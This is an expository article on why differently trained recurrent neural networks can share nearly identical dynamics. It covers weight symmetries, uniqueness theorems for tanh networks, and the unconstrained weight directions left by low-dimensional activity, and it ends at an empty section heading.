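# Non-uniqueness of recurrent network connectivity: why different trained RNNs can produce near-identical dynamics

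## Recurrent networks, their weights, and what "the same dynamics" means

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its state at each moment depends on its previous state as well as the current input. Engineers use RNNs to process sequences such as speech and text. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. They train a network on a task that an animal can perform, then study the network to form hypotheses about how neurons might do the same task. The connectivity matrix W contains the strength of every connection between units, and together with the network's other parameters it determines how activity unfolds. Many different matrices can produce the same or nearly the same activity, which researchers call degeneracy.

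Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, separate two problems. The forward problem is to find the activity that a given set of weights produces, which a simulation can do. The inverse problem is to find what weights could have produced a given pattern of activity. Neuroscientists mostly face the inverse problem, because they can observe the activity of neurons more easily than the strength of synapses. Someone who trains an artificial network can inspect every weight but still faces a form of degeneracy, because the weights that training found may be only one of many sets that would have worked.

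### The equations

The hidden state h(t) is a list of numbers, one per unit, at time step t. The standard update rule is

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Each unit adds up the previous activity of all the units, weighted by its row of W. It then adds the current input x(t), weighted by the input weights U, and a constant bias b. The tanh function squashes the total into the range from −1 to 1. Without this nonlinearity, the network could only scale and mix its inputs. The readout weights V then turn the state h(t) into an output, y(t) = V h(t).

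This example network has two units. Unit 1 receives its own previous activity with weight 0.8 and unit 2's with weight −0.5. Unit 2 receives unit 1's previous activity with weight 0.6 and its own with weight 0.4. Only unit 1 receives the input, with weight 1. The biases are zero, and the output is the sum of the two units' activities. The network starts at (0, 0), and a single input pulse of size 1 arrives at the first step.

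| Step | Input | Total into unit 1 | Total into unit 2 | State after tanh | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | (0.76, 0.00) | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 | 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 | (0.54, 0.43) | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.54 − 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.22 | 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.50 | (0.22, 0.46) | 0.68 |

The input is gone by step 2, but the recurrence keeps the activity going and passes it from unit 1 to unit 2.

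Neuroscientists often prefer a version in continuous time:

τ dh/dt = −h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

Here τ is each unit's time constant, the time over which its activity fades if nothing sustains it. The primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) explains that the continuous form is preferred because it allows more realistic dynamics, whereas in a discrete network two stimuli that are seconds apart in real life can occupy neighbouring steps. Simulating the continuous form in small time steps Δt turns the equation into h(t+Δt) = (1 − Δt/τ) h(t) + (Δt/τ) tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b). *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when Δt equals τ, the first term vanishes and this becomes the discrete rule. Much of the theory uses a close variant, τ dh/dt = −h + W φ(h) + U x, where h is the current flowing into each unit, φ is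 a nonlinearity, and φ(h) is the unit's firing rate.

Training starts from random weights. The network runs on example inputs, and the loss is measured, usually as the mean squared difference between the outputs and the desired outputs. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because each weight acts at every time step, the calculation follows its effects through the whole sequence, a procedure called backpropagation through time. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical recipe: 128 units, initial weights drawn uniformly from about −0.09 to 0.09, a hidden state of zero at the start, and a halt soon after the error falls below a set threshold. The loss in that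 paper depends only on the outputs, so any two arrangements of the 16,384 recurrent weights that give the same outputs have the same loss.

### The vocabulary of dynamics

A trajectory is the path the state takes over time. In the example above, it runs from (0, 0) through (0.76, 0.00) and (0.54, 0.43) to (0.22, 0.46).

A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps onto itself while the input stays constant. With no input, (0, 0) is a fixed point of the two-unit network. In larger networks, researchers look for fixed points numerically. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual method, due to Sussillo and Barak, which minimises ½‖F(h, x) − h‖² over states h, where F is the update rule. This quantity is zero exactly when h is a fixed point.

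Khona and Fiete define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. It can be a single stable fixed point, a closed loop called a limit cycle, or a continuous line of resting states called a line attractor. A limit cycle forms when Huang and colleagues train a network to generate a sine wave. A line attractor can store a quantity such as the running total of an input. In the flip-flop task, each of N channels delivers occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the latest pulse from each channel. Trained networks form 2^N fixed points, one for each combination of latest pulses, or eight for three channels.

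An eigenvector of W is a pattern of activity that W only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, which determines how fast the pattern grows or fades. In a continuous-time network without the squashing function, a pattern with eigenvalue λ below 1 fades with a decay time constant of τ/(1 − λ), the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. With τ = 10 milliseconds, the time constant is 10 milliseconds for λ = 0, 100 milliseconds for λ = 0.9, and 1 second for λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 the pattern never fades, and the network has a line attractor. Complex eigenvalues make the activity rotate. The two-unit network has eigenvalues 0.6 ± 0.51i, so near (0, 0) its state spirals inward, shrinking by about a fifth per step and completing a turn in about nine steps. In a nonlinear network, eigenvalues determine stability only near a fixed point, as *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation,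 and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) states.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent columns. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because its second column is twice its first. Multiplying each number in the list (2, 1) by each number in the list (1, 2) gives all four entries, and the recurrent input always lies along the direction (2, 1), whatever the network's state. A rank-one network of 1,000 units therefore needs only 2,000 numbers to specify its million connections, and its recurrent activity is one-dimensional. Theorists favour low-rank networks, whose matrices are built from a few such pairs of lists, for this reason.

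### Four senses of "the same"

Two networks are the same in the weakest sense if they give the same outputs on the task. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* reports trained networks that make equivalent binary decisions, even though some represent elapsed time with oscillating activity and others with activity that ramps or decays.

Two networks can produce the same output through different dynamics. In a simple example, the task is to receive a pulse at step 1 and report it at step 3. Each network has three linear units, with the input entering at unit 1 and the output read from unit 3. In the first network, unit 1 feeds itself with weight 1 and also feeds unit 3, so it holds the pulse indefinitely. In the second, unit 1 feeds unit 2, which feeds unit 3. Both output 1 at step 3, but the first network's state is then (1, 0, 1) and the second's is (0, 0, 1). The first weight matrix has an eigenvalue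 of 1, while all the second's eigenvalues are 0. At step 4, the first network still outputs 1, while the second outputs 0. Neuroscientists seriously consider larger versions of these two designs as competing explanations of how a brain circuit accumulates evidence. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, by Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, calls them the line attractor and the feedforward chain.

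A stricter standard is that each unit in one network can be paired with a unit in the other that has the same activity over time on the inputs tested. This seems to be the most that any recording could establish, but it still doesn't determine the weights. For example, the two-unit network above could have a third unit that receives input only from itself and also connects to unit 1. Its self-connection is 0.5 in network A and 2 in network B. If the third unit starts at zero, it stays there whatever the network's input, so A and B match in every unit and every output for every input sequence. If the third unit is instead pushed to 0.1, its activity in A fades to 0.05 and then 0.02. In B it climbs through 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and settles near 0.96, where it keeps driving unit 1, so B has attractors that it never reaches when the third unit starts at zero.

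Two networks can also have the same latent dynamics. In many trained networks, a few summary variables capture most of the population's activity, and two networks can share the rule by which those variables change while their individual units behave differently. For example, if the population's state circles in a plane, unit 17 might follow the horizontal coordinate in one network and the vertical in the other. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two rank-one networks with different connectivity whose latent activity and outputs coincided, even with noise added to the input. This standard is weaker than matching every unit in that it allows units to differ, but stronger in that the rule must also match for latent states that a given set of trials may never have reached.

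The strictest standard requires two networks to map every state h, including states neither has visited, to the same next state. A and B do not meet it. Two tanh networks can meet it only if their weights and biases are identical, because W h + b must agree for every h. Setting h to zero shows that the biases match, and making one unit nonzero at a time shows that the columns of W match.

A fairer comparison allows for relabelling, since how the units are numbered hardly matters. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) uses topological conjugacy. Let f and g be the update rules of the two networks, and let r be a one-to-one matching between the states of the first and those of the second (in standard usage, continuous in both directions). The networks are conjugate if r(f(s)) = g(r(s)) for every state s, which means that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling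 and then updating. Similar shapes are not enough, because the states of two networks can move around the same circle at different speeds, tracing the same shape under different update rules.

Conjugacy is hard to test because the relabelling could be almost any function. Many comparisons of trained networks instead use Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule to each network's activity in an expanded set of coordinates and measures how closely a rotation or reflection can turn one rule into the other. Godara and colleagues prove that DSA can place conjugate systems far apart when their relabelling does not act as a rotation, and can match systems that are not conjugate when the rotation that aligns them corresponds to no relabelling of states. A small DSA distance is therefore some evidence of shared dynamics, but not proof.

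### Where the freedom comes from

Five sources of degeneracy recur in the literature.

1. Weight symmetries: renumbering the units, or flipping the sign of a tanh unit together with its bias and all its connections to and from the rest of the network, leaves the input-output map exactly as it was, and for networks that meet certain conditions (which exclude idle units like the third one above) no other change does.
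2. Directions that activity never visits: W affects behaviour only through the states it acts on, so any change to W that has no effect on those states is invisible.
3. Structure that cancels in population averages: in large low-rank networks the latent dynamics depend on averages over units, and Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, show that different distributions of weights can share the averages that count.
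4. Unrecorded units: an experimenter usually sees a small fraction of a circuit, and a model of the visible part can reproduce its activity with connections that make up for the missing neurons.
5. Randomness in training: different random starts lead to different weights, so that ordinary training returns, in the words of Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, "a single point in a vast space of task-compatible solutions".

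These sources of non-uniqueness differ in kind. Unrecorded units are a limitation of the data, which a better microscope would help reduce. Random initialization determines which of the available solutions a particular network reaches, but it doesn't add new ones.

### Would another network show the same circuit?

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in a trained network's weight matrix, such as one group of units inhibiting another. Would a second network, trained equally well on the same task, have the same circuit?

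Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, examined this question in 200 networks that had started from different random weights. The task was to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They summarised each network as a small circuit of eight interacting nodes, and the circuits fell into three clusters. The differences between clusters were real, since a circuit from one cluster fitted the activity of networks in another markedly worse. Yet the average circuit of every cluster had the same core, in which the nodes for the cue inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature. A researcher who studied only one network would have been right about the inhibition but might well have been wrong about how evenly it was balanced.

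Even the inhibition depended on the networks' nonlinearity, which is chosen before training. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks with different nonlinearities on a version of the same task, to similar levels of performance. Networks with a rectified linear function, which passes positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, again inhibited the irrelevant nodes. In tanh networks, the cue instead drove the irrelevant nodes to the flat top of the tanh curve, where further input barely changes their activity and so cannot affect the network's choice.

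The literature is divided on whether networks trained on the same task develop the same dynamics. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* argues that such networks differ widely in their weights but share a layout of fixed points. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions even among networks trained with identical settings.

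## When the weights are unique: proofs from the complete input-output map

Feeding inputs to a network and recording its outputs can reveal at most its input-output map, which gives the output for every possible input sequence. In a linear network, this map leaves most of the weights undetermined, but in most networks with a nonlinearity such as tanh, it determines every weight up to renumbering the units and flipping some signs.

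### Linear networks

Without the tanh and the bias, the update rule becomes h(t) = W h(t−1) + U x(t), with output y(t) = V h(t). Let T be any invertible matrix, that is, one whose effect a second matrix T⁻¹ undoes. Writing the state as h = Tz gives

z(t) = T⁻¹WT z(t−1) + T⁻¹U x(t), y(t) = VT z(t)

This is another linear network, with recurrent weights T⁻¹WT, input weights T⁻¹U and readout weights VT. It gives the same output as the first network for every input. Control theorists call this a change of basis, and usually write the three matrices as A, B and C. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* notes that, apart from degenerate cases, this is the only way to change a linear network's weights without changing its input-output map. A network of 128 linear units with one input and one output has 16,640 weights, and T has 16,384 free entries, so the input-output map fixes only 256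 combinations of the weights.

A two-unit network shows what this does to a circuit. Each unit excites the other with weight 0.3 and itself with weight 0.5. The input reaches unit 1 with weight 1 and unit 2 with weight 0.5, and the output is unit 1's activity. If T has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the new recurrent matrix has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0, 0.2). Unit 2 still drives unit 1, but unit 1 no longer drives unit 2. If T instead has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both connections between the units vanish. The table gives each network's outputs over three steps, after a single input pulse of size 1 at the first step.

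| Network | Self-connections | Unit 2 to 1 | Unit 1 to 2 | Input weights | Readout weights | Outputs if linear | Outputs with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.65, 0.49 | 0.76, 0.48, 0.35 |
| One-way | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.65, 0.49 | 0.76, 0.44, 0.31 |
| Unconnected | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.65, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.52, 0.37 |
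| Reciprocal, unit 2 sign-flipped | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.65, 0.49 | 0.76, 0.48, 0.35 |

All four matrices have eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, which a change of basis preserves. But no experiment on inputs and outputs could show whether linear units excite each other, or whether they interact at all. With tanh units, the reciprocal, one-way and unconnected networks give different outputs, and only the sign-flipped network still matches the reciprocal one.

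### Albertini and Sontag's theorem

The first proof of this kind concerned feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without loops. Sussmann showed in 1992 that two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, and no redundant units, compute the same function only if swapping units and reversing signs turns one into the other. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts) lists the redundancies that Sussmann had to exclude: a unit with no outgoing weight, a unit with no incoming weight, and two units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or opposite. Later proofs covered several hidden layers, and *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) covered a wider family of activation functions.

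Albertini and Sontag proved a recurrent version in 1993, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*. Their networks have no biases and follow h(t) = σ(W h(t−1) + U x(t)) and y(t) = V h(t), or the corresponding differential equation, where σ is the activation function each unit applies to its total input. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* also covers both leaky continuous-time forms that neuroscientists use, under somewhat stricter conditions on the weights.

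The activation function σ must be odd, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), and must have the independence property. This property concerns stretched and shifted copies of σ, such as tanh(2a) and tanh(a + 1), where no copy equals another or its negative. It holds if a weighted sum of any such copies and a constant is zero everywhere only when all the coefficients are zero. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that tanh and arctan have the property and that polynomials do not. The function a³ fails because every stretched and shifted copy is a combination of 1, a, a² and a³, so any four copies and a constant can be combined to give zero without all the coefficients being zero. The function tanh has the property because, when extended to complex numbers, it becomes infinite at certain points, which move when the function is stretched or shifted. Near a point where one copy becomes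 infinite and the others stay finite, the others cannot cancel it.

Every unit must also receive some input directly, and no two units may have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite. With a single input channel, the input weights must all be nonzero and differ in absolute value. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one, but networks with a designed structure often don't. In a stack of two recurrent layers, for example, the second layer receives the external input only through the first, so its direct input weights are all zero. Albertini and Dai Pra call the condition an undesirable constraint for this reason. The condition also excludes the idle third unit of networks A and B in the previous section, whose self-connection could be 0.5 or 2 without changing any output.

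The network must also be observable, meaning that for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduced this to two checks on the weights. First, every unit must influence the output, directly or through a chain of connections. One can check this by marking the units that the readout uses, then marking any unit that connects to a marked unit, and repeating until no new units turn up. Second, no nonzero pattern of activity may give zero when multiplied by W and also when multiplied by V, because a network that started in such a pattern would produce the same outputs as one that started at zero. According to Albertini and Dai Pra, a network that passes the first check but fails the second still has unique weights, and only its starting state is ambiguous.

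Under these conditions, two networks with the same input-output map must have the same number of units, and their weights can differ only in how the units are numbered and in the signs of some units. Flipping a unit's sign reverses the signs of all its weights except its self-connection. The starting state, which need not be zero, is also unique up to the same renumbering and flips.

A separate proof for discrete time shows how one could recover the weights in principle. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag start the network at zero and require the readout to use every unit. After one step, the output is Vσ(Ux), a weighted sum of one curve per unit. By the independence property, only one set of curves can produce this sum, which gives U and V up to order and sign. W can then be found by applying a tiny pulse at step 1, no input until step k, and then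 an input x. For an activation function with slope 1 at zero, the pulse changes the output at step k in proportion to V D(x) Wᵏ⁻¹U, where the diagonal matrix D(x) contains the slope of each unit's curve at that input. Varying x separates the units' contributions again and reveals Wᵏ⁻¹U. Repeating this for each k gives the matrices U, WU, W²U, .... If their columns span the state space, they determine W, since multiplying each matrix by W gives the next.

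### Why a nonlinearity removes the freedom

A change of basis works in a linear network because T and T⁻¹ cancel. In a nonlinear network, the activation function stands between them. Writing h = Tz gives

z(t) = T⁻¹σ(WT z(t−1) + U x(t))

For this to be a network of the original kind, it must equal σ(T⁻¹WT z(t−1) + T⁻¹U x(t)). This requires σ(Tv) = Tσ(v) for every list of numbers v. Mixing two units breaks this rule. For example, if one row of T adds two units that each have a total of 1, tanh of the sum is 0.96, but the sum of the tanh values is 1.52.

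Albertini and Sontag prove that no T that mixes units can satisfy the rule. Suppose a row of T has nonzero entries for units i and j. Differentiating the rule with respect to vᵢ shows that the slope of σ at the mixed total equals its slope at vᵢ. Differentiating with respect to vⱼ shows that it also equals the slope at vⱼ. The slopes at vᵢ and vⱼ would then be equal for any values of vᵢ and vⱼ, which is possible only if σ is a straight line. Each row of T can therefore have only one nonzero entry, t, which must satisfy σ(ta) = tσ(a) for all a. For tanh, t can only be 1 or −1.

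This argument rules out other changes of basis, but two networks might still have the same input-output map without being related by a change of basis. The independence property rules that out. A single feedforward unit with output c tanh(bx) illustrates this. Its slope at zero is 6 both when b = 2 and c = 3 and when b = 1 and c = 6, but the output levels off at 3 in the first case and at 6 in the second. Small inputs determine only the product bc, as in a linear network. Larger inputs determine b and c individually, except that both signs can be flipped together.

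There are n! ways to number n units and 2ⁿ ways to choose their signs, so each network has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions, including itself. That makes 8 for two units, 48 for three, and about 10²⁵⁴ for 128. The number is finite, and for networks that meet the theorem's conditions, no continuous path of equivalent weights connects one version to another. Renumbering changes only the labels in a circuit diagram, but it makes the raw distance between two weight matrices meaningless until the units are matched. Sign flips matter more for interpreting a circuit. In the table, flipping unit 2 turns mutual excitation into mutual inhibition with identical outputs. The complete input-output map of a tanh network therefore cannot determine whether a connection between two units is excitatory or inhibitory, though it does determine the product of the weights around a loop, which is 0.09 in both versions.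 If the activation function is not odd, the sign flips disappear and, under mild conditions, Albertini and Sontag's result leaves only renumbering.

### Rectified units and redundant units

With the rectified linear function (ReLU), doubling a unit's total input doubles its activity, so T can contain any positive scaling factor. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes this positive rescaling in its catalogue of weight symmetries. In a recurrent network, one can double all the weights into a unit, along with its bias and starting activity, and halve all the weights out of it. The unit's self-connection stays the same because the two changes cancel. If the reciprocal circuit has ReLU units, rescaling unit 2 changes the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 from 0.3 to 0.6, and the return connection from 0.3 to 0.15. The two connections are no longer equal,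 but the circuit's outputs are identical. Rescaling doesn't change the signs of the connections, whereas in tanh networks the signs can change but the sizes stay the same.

ReLU networks can also have freedom beyond renumbering and rescaling, because ReLU lacks the independence property, as the identity ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a shows. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this identity to build two different networks with three hidden units each. Reversing the signs of all the incoming weights and biases changes the summed output only by a constant, which the output bias can absorb. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) finds extra freedom even at typical weight settings of certain deeper networks, depending on the signs of the second-layer weights. However, for any architecture whose layers never widen, Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs.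 parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* constructs networks with no symmetries beyond renumbering and rescaling. These results are for feedforward networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that one can unroll a recurrent network into a feedforward one with the same weights at every step, but any relabelling must then be consistent over time.

Redundant units let some weights vary continuously without changing the output in tanh networks too. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights and the same starting activity. They remain identical, so only the sum of their outgoing weights to each target matters. Outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.3 are equivalent to 0.6 and 0, or to 5 and −4.4. A unit with no path to the output can have any incoming weights. Albertini and Sontag show that deleting such units leaves the input-output map unchanged, so researchers can remove them before looking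 for a unique circuit.

Farrugia-Roberts examined this redundancy in feedforward tanh networks with one hidden layer. An irreducible network has finitely many equivalents, each isolated from the others, but the equivalents of a network with a redundant unit form a single connected set. If at least half the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalents. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing a redundant network, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training does not select weights at random and may favour simple solutions that leave some units unused. The rarity of redundancy among random weights is therefore weak evidence that trained networks avoid it.

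### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem compares two networks over all possible input sequences, but one sequence can be enough. For continuous-time networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, Albertini and Sontag prove that a single, arbitrarily short input signal can distinguish every pair of networks that meet their conditions. Almost any random signal would work. However, the experimenter must know the output exactly, because the information about thousands of weights may lie in minute details of the curve. The proof provides no method for recovering the weights, and Albertini and Sontag left noise, data requirements and practical algorithms to later work.

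They showed that the input-output map still determines the weights, up to a few scaling factors, when the activation function is known only to belong to a broad class of suitable functions. Other papers widen the range of networks. Al-Falou and Trummer (2003), in *Identifiability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, determined which minimal networks are equivalent for a large set of Elman networks, a standard type of discrete-time RNN. *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) considers networks in which an experimenter can drive only some units and measure only some. This is closer to laboratory conditions, but the analysis still requires perfect input-output data and advance knowledge of the nonlinearity and of which connections exist.

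Exact knowledge of the outputs is the hardest requirement to relax. With an input pulse of 0.1 instead of 1, the reciprocal and one-way tanh networks in the table give second-step outputs of 0.06473 and 0.06466. Measurement noise of 1 percent would hide this difference of about 0.1 percent, even though only the reciprocal network has a feedback connection. Larger inputs make these two networks easier to distinguish, but they don't always help. For example, suppose two feedforward tanh units have the same input weight, biases of 0 and 0.0001, and outgoing weights of −100 and 100. Their combined output is at most 0.01 for any input, so the pair is almost indistinguishable from one with outgoing weights of zero.

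Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, show that this runaway cannot occur near a network without redundant units. If a sequence of one-hidden-layer tanh networks approaches the function of such a network, and all have the same number of hidden units, their weights stay bounded. Together with uniqueness, this means the weights approach one of the network's equivalent versions. The result does not specify how close the functions must be before the weights are close, and it has not been extended to recurrent networks. *Contravariance Theory* notes that weights can be exactly identifiable even when some change to them has almost no effect on the output.

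If two trained networks meet the theorem's conditions and their weights differ by more than renumbering and sign flips, some input must make their outputs differ, but that input need not occur in the task. In the flip-flop task, for example, every pulse is +1 or −1, so the training loss does not directly constrain the response to a pulse of 0.3. Two networks can solve the task perfectly and still respond differently to that pulse, in which case the theorem does not require their weights to match. Even on the task's own inputs, activity may vary along only a few directions of the state space, which leaves many weights unconstrained.

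## When limited activity leaves the weights open: the geometry of the solution space

A recurrent weight affects a network only by multiplying a firing rate, so if the rates during a task span only a few directions, many different rows of W give a unit the same recurrent input at every moment.

Let P be the matrix that projects any list of rates r onto the span of the rates that occur, so that Pr = r whenever r is one of them. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. For any matrix Δ of the same size as W, define W′ = W + Δ(I − P). Then

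W′r = Wr + Δ(r − Pr) = Wr

Every unit therefore gets the same recurrent input from W′ as from W. If two networks with these matrices start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they take the same first step. Their new rates are identical and still lie in the span, so the second step is also the same, and so on for all later steps. If the input weights and biases are fixed, no other change to a tanh network's recurrent weights preserves the activity of every unit. Because tanh is one-to-one, the activity determines each unit's total input, and two matrices can produce the same totals only if their difference maps every rate vector that occurred to zero.

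Suppose a network has 100 units and its rates span 5 dimensions. The activity fixes only 5 combinations of each unit's 100 incoming weights, so 95 directions are free per unit, and 9,500 of the 10,000 dimensions of W are free overall. If the rates spanned 10 dimensions, 9,000 would still be free. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves the same count for linear systems, where n variables that visit k dimensions leave n(n − k) free parameters. If the input varies enough, all the systems consistent with an experiment have the same input weights and the same dynamics within the visited dimensions, but can differ arbitrarily outside them. Another experiment narrows the possibilities only if it reaches new dimensions.

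Setting Δ = −W gives the solution WP, whose rank is at most 5. So whatever the rank of the original matrix, a low-rank matrix can produce the same activity. *JEDI* (2026), for example, fits recurrent networks to neural recordings with a low-rank penalty. The penalty narrows the range of possible matrices, as intended, but a good low-rank fit is not evidence that the original matrix had low rank.

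### What training does with the free directions

In gradient descent, the update to a unit's incoming weights is a sum over time steps of an error signal multiplied by the rates of the units that feed it, so the update lies in the span of those rates. *TRGP* (2022), a paper on training a network on several tasks in turn, uses the same fact about layers of feedforward networks. Plain gradient descent leaves the weights at their random starting values along any direction in which activity has no component during training. Two networks that start from different random weights will still differ along those directions however long they train. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would instead push these components towards zero.

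In *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020) use the free directions to train a recurrent network on a new task while preserving the dynamics in the subspaces that earlier tasks use. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) explains that their learning rule multiplies the gradient by projection matrices that remove the directions that would interfere with earlier tasks. However, a new task may need those directions. In the extreme case, which *TRGP* describes for a feedforward layer, the second task's inputs lie entirely within the subspace of the first task's inputs, so the projected update is zero and the layer's weights never change.

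### Responses to a push off the usual path

Networks that match on the visited states can behave very differently elsewhere. Suppose two tanh units each have their own input channel, and a task always sends the same signal through both. The table compares three networks in which each unit's self-connection and its connection from the other unit add up to 0.8. If both units start at zero, their rates stay equal and span only the direction (1, 1). When both rates are a, each unit receives a recurrent input of 0.8a in all three networks.

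| Network | Weight from itself | Weight from the other unit | Both units after a shared pulse of 1 (three steps) | Unit 1 after a push to (0.1, −0.1) (three steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual excitation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.76, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.020, 0.004, 0.001 |
| Unconnected | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.080, 0.064, 0.051 |
| Mutual inhibition | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.76, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 |

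After the push, unit 2's activity is the negative of unit 1's. Mutual excitation removes the difference between the units almost at once, but mutual inhibition amplifies this tiny imbalance into a choice, with one unit settling near 0.96 and the other near −0.96. In recordings from the task, this decision circuit is indistinguishable from two unconnected units.

A pulse through only one channel would reveal the difference, but the task never includes one. Silencing a unit would also move the state off its usual path.

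Noise can have the same effect without any intervention. Near rest, the mutual inhibition network amplifies any small difference between its units, so random fluctuations would soon reveal the inhibition. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, note that systems with random forcing often have stronger identifiability guarantees, because the noise probes the whole state space. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derive equations for a wide range of models in which neurons fire irregularly around a steady average. The equations give the effective direct connection between two neurons from measurable statistics of the activity, especially its high-frequency correlations. This is an exception to the pessimistic count above, but it requires fluctuations that reach the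 relevant directions and recordings fast enough to capture them.

### Why the freedom is often only approximate

The number of free directions depends on how many dimensions the firing rates span. A nonlinearity can make the rates span many more dimensions than the currents do. Suppose a latent variable κ sets the currents into two units, κ into the first and 2κ into the second. The currents always lie on one line through the origin, so they span one dimension. The rates are tanh(κ) and tanh(2κ), or about (0.10, 0.20) when κ is 0.1 and (0.76, 0.96) when κ is 1. No single line through the origin contains both points, so the rates span two dimensions.

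If the currents of 100 units are multiples of κ, with no two multiples equal or opposite, the rates span all 100 dimensions. This follows from the independence property of tanh that Albertini and Sontag use in their proof. In principle, activity with only one latent variable could therefore leave no free directions in the weights.

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, argue more generally that low-dimensional computations can generate high-dimensional activity. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes two measures of dimensionality. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of variables needed to locate the state on the surface or curve it occupies. Embedding dimensionality is the number of straight directions needed to contain a given share of the activity.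 A ring twisted like an elastic band has an intrinsic dimensionality of one but a much larger embedding dimensionality. Only the embedding dimensionality matters for the weights, because each unit takes a weighted sum of rates.

Researchers often measure the dimension of activity with the participation dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of activity along one of its principal directions. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that this number differs between units' inputs and outputs unless the network is linear. It is also a poor guide to the exact number of dimensions the activity spans. If the variance is 1 in each of five directions and 0.001 in each of the other 95, the participation dimension is about 5.2, although the activity spans 100 dimensions. Changing a unit's incoming weights by a length of 1 along one of the weak directions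 typically changes its input by only about 0.03. In a network of 100 units, 9,500 directions in weight space (95 per unit) are therefore nearly free, although small errors can still accumulate along a line attractor.

The activity of linear networks can also span every dimension. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) groups all the matrices that produce the same trajectory from a given starting state. Casolo and colleagues recount that earlier work proved almost every linear system is the only member of its group, given one complete, noiseless trajectory without external input. They point out that this result assumes dense matrices, in which every variable affects every other. The guarantee can fail if many entries are zero. For example, two linear leaky units that receive no connections fade at the same rate, so their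 activities keep a fixed ratio and a single trajectory can't separate their effects on other units.

Casolo and colleagues prove that, for large random matrices, it becomes likely that no starting state would identify the matrix once the share of zeros passes about 1 − ln(n)/n, or roughly 95 percent for 100 variables. The probability is at least about 12 percent at 95 percent zeros and almost 100 percent at 98 percent. Since biological networks are often sparse, researchers can't assume that a good linear fit has found the true connections.

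### One problem per unit

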